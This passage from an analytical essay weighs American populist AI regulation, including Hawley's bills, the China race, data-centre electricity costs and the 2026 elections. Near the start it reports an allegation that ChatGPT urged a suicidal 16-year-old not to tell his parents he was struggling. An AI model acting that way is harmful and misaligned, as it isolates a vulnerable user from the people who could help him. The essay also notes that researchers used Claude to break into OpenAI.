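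Her argument is strongest against government control of AI development, which neither the LEAD Act nor the GUARD Act would impose. Her Anthropic example shows that one company took care with one model. Hawley replies that companies profit from keeping users engaged and "won't change unless the law forces them to change". He cites the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Parental controls can help families who know there is a danger, but Adam's parents allege that the chatbot urged him not to tell them he was struggling.

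Hawley also rejects the idea that engineers and investors should decide because they know more. He argues that the choice belongs to citizens and that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". Melugin doubts officials' competence, but this does not fully rebut Hawley's argument, since voters can remove a bad senator but not a bad chief executive. Those doubts are still a reason for Hawley to prefer simple rules that officials can apply without predicting where the technology will go.

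### Would China pull ahead?

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee answered him in September by pointing to China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." This argument depends on four claims: that Hawley's rules would slow American developers, that Chinese developers would not slow down, that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that losing it would be very harmful.

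Sacks has argued this most insistently. In June 2026 he said that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose America the race. He put America's lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Sacks called this "concerning" and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

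Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models overall. It was 95 days behind by the method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which finds the first publicly available closed model that matched the score of a given open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a single reading can mislead.

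The gap is wider in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found GLM-5.3's predecessor four to seven months behind. The institute's previous estimate for open-weight models had been six to ten months, which suggests that the Chinese companies were catching up.

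These figures support Sacks's view that the lead is a matter of months, and in general ability it is shorter than he said in June. But the figures compare only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

Moonshot came within three months of American developers when none of Hawley's bills was law, so the narrow gap is not evidence that his rules would slow those developers. Congress can use that lead to judge how much delay the country can tolerate, but not how much delay a bill would cause. That would require an estimate of how long the Energy Department's tests would take or how many products companies would withhold for fear of lawsuits. Reason writes only that the bills would take up developers' "time and resources".

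If the tests delayed a model's release by 30 days, the lead that Raschka measured would shrink by about a third, because he counts from the date of public release, but no Chinese model would have improved. The American company could keep using its model internally and train the next one, since the testing bill restricts only release outside the company. It would lose a month of sales and of learning from customers, which matters, but not a month of research. The delay could also be shorter, because the duty to cooperate begins when a developer starts to train a covered model, so the department could begin its work well before release.

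The China argument is stronger against the personal-data bill. If American companies lost access to much of their training data and Chinese ones did not, American models could get worse, and faster testing or better paperwork would not help. The testing bill creates a security risk because it has no rules for protecting the model weights that developers hand over. A spy who copied them could immediately eliminate the American lead on that model, although the Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets.

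China regulates AI too, although Trump, Solender reported, wrote in September that President Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Since 2023 China has required security assessments and the registration of algorithms for public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Moonshot came close to the American leaders under that system, so some government checks are evidently compatible with fast progress. But China's rules are largely about controlling what chatbots tell the public, and they do not show that Hawley's tests or lawsuits would burden developers as little.

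Hawley also wants to be tough on China, as his bill against AI collaboration shows. The LEAD Act would ban foreign developers from offering AI systems in the United States unless they appointed an agent there to receive legal papers. An American business that built a product on Kimi K3 could be liable in Moonshot's place if the courts could not reach Moonshot. This would give American businesses a reason to choose American models, but it would not help American companies compete in other countries, where much of the race will take place.

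It is less clear what losing the race would mean. Melugin argues that people who fear Elon Musk being in charge of AI should fear the Chinese Communist Party far more. But a Chinese company can have the best model for a few weeks without its government controlling AI outside China. The Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a coding test in July, but an American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest overall score in December. Falling behind would do lasting harm if the leader could use its advantage to stop others from catching up, or to attack them before they did.

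Such an attack is easiest to imagine in cybersecurity. Sacks himself described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". If he is right, the United States has good reason both to get such models before China does and to test them before release.

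## Is the populist position incoherent, and are its fears overblown?

Besides attacking Hawley's bills, critics accuse the populists of contradicting themselves and of frightening people about AI without good reason. Most of the supposed contradictions are trade-offs between goals that are hard to achieve together. Such trade-offs don't require any of the populists' beliefs to be false, as a contradiction would.

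### Hawley in 2019 and 2025

In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) compared two of Hawley's statements. In a 2019 newspaper article, Hawley fondly recalled the Moon landing, when "innovation meant something grand", and wanted technology that would cure diseases, transform travel and reach the stars. Pethokoukis noted that American companies had since restored the country's ability to fly in space, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might help with all three goals. Yet in September 2025 Hawley warned that AI could help genetically modified people rule over everyone else.

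In 2019, Hawley also asked an audience of young conservatives what "big innovation" the technology companies had given the country. Boehm (2019), in *Josh Hawley*, answered with cochlear implants, laser eye surgery and advanced artificial limbs. Those examples show that technology had not stalled, but they do little to defend the social media companies Hawley was attacking.

Hawley's complaints that some technology is trivial and that AI is powerful enough to remake society don't contradict each other. He made them six years apart, about different products, and both times he asked whether the technology served ordinary people. He also already wanted to regulate technology in 2019, when he introduced a bill to outlaw infinite scrolling on social media in the same week as his speech that year.

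The federal tests Hawley proposes would apply to a whole AI model, which can serve many purposes. The same model may help design a drug and replace a clerk, so any delay that protected the clerk would also hold up the drug. Pethokoukis has identified a drawback that Hawley must weigh, but not a contradiction in his position.

### Washington, the states and Bernie Sanders

Populists distrust Washington yet ask it to control AI. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Joe Allen, who used to cover transhumanism for Bannon's podcast, said in September 2026 that the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint". People who distrust both officials and companies still have to decide which should have the final say, and it is coherent for Hawley to choose officials on the grounds that voters can remove the politicians in charge. But people who distrust officials should also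 want laws that give those officials little discretion, and Hawley's bills give the energy secretary a great deal.

Greene and Hawley are different politicians, so her defence of states' rights needn't match his federal bills. The two positions are also compatible, despite appearances, because Congress can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, as the LEAD Act would.

Hawley's bill on data centres' electricity declares the centres a matter of interstate commerce, and Thierer relies on Congress's power over interstate commerce when he calls for preemption. The bill makes it hard for Hawley to argue that the Constitution bars Congress from overriding state AI laws, though he can still argue that Congress should leave them alone.

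Some critics notice how much the populists sound like the left. In the Reason podcast *MAGA Is Wrong About AI. Trump Is Right*, Suderman, Mangu-Ward and colleagues (2025) discussed how populist attacks on technology mirror those from parts of the labour left. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke from the same Washington stage on 15 September 2026, at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Both men demanded tougher rules, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home.

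Bannon and Sanders can share a stage without endorsing each other's China policy, and politicians who disagree about most things often pass bills together. Their disagreement would matter if they had to govern together, because Beijing has little reason to sign a pause with a government that is cutting off its chip supply, unless Washington offers to restore it as part of the deal. They can therefore oppose the industry's proposals together more easily than they can agree on proposals of their own.

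### Barthold's appeal for an alliance

Corbin Barthold also wants Republicans to support AI, but he would rather win the populists over than defeat them. His autumn 2025 essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, draws on the political theorist Frank Meyer. In the early 1960s Meyer argued that American conservatism needed both libertarians, who stressed freedom, and traditionalists, who stressed virtue and order. Their common enemies, communism and collectivist liberalism, held them together. Barthold thinks the tech right and the populist right now have a similar relationship, with "woke progressivism" as the common enemy.

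He asks both sides to make concessions. The technology industry must accept that populists bring the votes, remain open to reasonable legal limits, and show how AI helps families, for example by giving parents an alternative to what schools teach. He concedes that the moratorium "went too far" because it came with no plan for federal rules. Populists must remember that most conservative families want rising living standards, which depend on growth. He adds that populists need talented people to replace the elites they resent, and that the tech right has many.

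This argument is about keeping a coalition together, so it cannot show which AI rules are right. Barthold openly stated in *Tech Progress in Weimar America* that his motive was to keep the Republican Party from turning against AI. He also wrote that he dislikes Trump and that his editors had removed some of his criticism of the president.

Barthold's alliance would last only while each side feared the left more than it feared the other side, and Bannon's appearance with Sanders suggests that some populists no longer do. Barthold's concession on legal limits may be more useful than his history, because once he accepts some limits, he and Hawley can argue about particular rules.

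### Jobs

Hawley's fear about work rests largely on one chief executive's five-year forecast for entry-level office jobs, and most of those five years are still to come.

National jobs reports cannot settle whether populists are right to fear that AI will eliminate office jobs. If offices cut 100,000 clerks while hospitals hired 150,000 people, total employment would rise by 50,000 and the clerks would still be out of work. The total also includes graduates who wanted office jobs but settled for shop work. A weak report would also be inconclusive, because high interest rates can reduce hiring even in jobs that AI cannot do. A better test is to compare occupations that AI can do with similar ones that it cannot.

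The forecast is about entry-level workers, so the comparison should be too. If hiring of junior clerks and paralegals fell sharply while hiring of trainee nurses and electricians held steady, that would support Hawley. If both fell together, a weak economy would be the more likely cause.

### Electricity bills

Hawley's claim that data centres raise household bills is easier to check, because large data centres have been running for years. His remedy is the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act. He and Blumenthal introduced it on 11 February, and the U.S. Senate sent it to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

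The bill covers private data centres that need at least 20 megawatts of power, except those serving certain federal agencies. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, they would have to get all their electricity, including back-up power, from sources separate from the public grid. The penalty for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day. Companies that built their own power plants would have to sign labour agreements for the construction, so Reason's comparison with the labour left has some basis. In an interview published by KBIA (2026), a Missouri public radio station, Hawley said the technology companies "can absolutely afford to pay for their own electricity".

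Existing data centres could stay on the grid for up to ten years if the energy secretary certified each year that they did not raise other customers' rates. Owners could pay credits to offset any increase. New data centres could not apply for a certificate, even if they would lower everyone's bills.

Extra demand can lower bills because much of what customers pay covers fixed costs such as power lines. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so 10 cents of the price of each kilowatt-hour covers those costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid needs no new equipment, that share falls to 8 cents. But if the grid is already full, supplying the data centre may require expensive construction, which can raise bills.

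In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) of the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data-centre growth reduced average household electricity rates by roughly 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may build where power is already cheap. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies later laid fibre-optic cables along those roads, which attracted data centres. The plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once the analysis allows for population and economic activity.

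The data end in 2024, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for much larger AI facilities if the grid cannot add capacity cheaply. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, data centres are now raising costs. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for 9 per cent of the wholesale power price from January to July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount. The cost came from auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available, so data centres can raise customers' bills before they are built.

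The consultancy E3 describes the evidence on electricity demand and rates as mixed. Texas and Virginia had some of the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases, while demand fell in California and New York and their rates rose most.

Hawley's fear therefore fits PJM in 2026 much better than the country as a whole up to 2024. But the GRID Act would treat every grid alike. The Act would protect households where power is scarce, and elsewhere it would stop new data centres from sharing the fixed costs. It would probably also increase demand for gas turbines, which already have long waiting lists. Letting new data centres apply for the certificate and pay the credits would protect households at a lower cost.

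### Safety

The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off new calls for AI laws. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. When the leaders of all the major AI companies asked for slower development and urgent federal legislation, Trump responded by writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*.

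Even if somebody planned the resignation for effect, the danger could still be real. Hashim and colleagues also reported that security researchers had used Anthropic's Claude to hack into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets.

People chose the target, so the break-in does not show that an AI system would attack anyone on its own. Still, it is hard to dismiss as a political ploy, and Sacks himself has compared one Anthropic model to a cyber weapon. The break-in supports the fear that AI will help people attack computer systems, but it offers much less support for Geoffrey Miller's call for something like a holy war on AI developers.

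### Did somebody manufacture the fear?

Sacks had made a broader accusation in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argued that a few wealthy donors had put more than $1 billion into work on catastrophic risks from AI. She linked them to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Sacks also cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

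The polls do not show that the money caused the difference. China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely journalists can criticise a technology that the government promotes. Sacks would need to show that Americans became more fearful after the donors' campaigns reached them, or that people who saw the campaigns became more fearful than people who did not.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaire donors talked about other dangers. If propaganda had created the public's fears, those fears should resemble the propaganda. His reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because 63 per cent of respondents in a September 2026 poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". By then, however, AI companies'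 own leaders were asking for a slowdown, so people did not need the donors to tell them that something might be wrong.

On 9 September 2026, Joe Lonsdale debated Allen before a hard-right audience in Dallas. He placed AI in an American tradition that included the railways and the Wright brothers' first flight, and he suggested that "psyops from China" (covert propaganda) lay behind the complaints about AI. Allen replied that the claim rested partly on a report on X about 200 accounts that few people had seen.

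Allen had the stronger argument in this exchange. Even if China ran all 200 accounts, they could hardly explain the opinions of millions of Americans who never saw them. Allen used loose rhetoric of his own, calling data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". But he also complained that billionaires were making decisions about people like him and "we were not consulted", and proof of Chinese propaganda would not address that complaint.

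### The November elections

The tech right has paid for persuasion too. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), supports light regulation and federal preemption. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

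The network entered three competitive races in the November 2026 general election, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and lost them all (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). In South Carolina it had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November.

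The losses do not show that voters rejected the network's views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Republicans in close races were at risk of losing whoever supported them. Most of the Republicans supported by Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from Anthropic, also lost, while the Democrats it supported won.

Party affiliation was not a factor in a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

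Voters were clearer about data centres. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of those votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that five Ohio communities approved outright bans and four banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The places that held votes were probably more hostile than average, since campaigners tend to organise where a project has already caused anger. But the opposition extended well beyond those places, as 76 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

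Lonsdale and Sacks have clearly failed to persuade most of these people. However, a voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without believing that AI will destroy jobs or escape human control. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents approved a ban and removed the mayor who had supported the project. They were entitled to do so, but their votes do not settle factual questions such as whether the centre would have raised their electricity bills.
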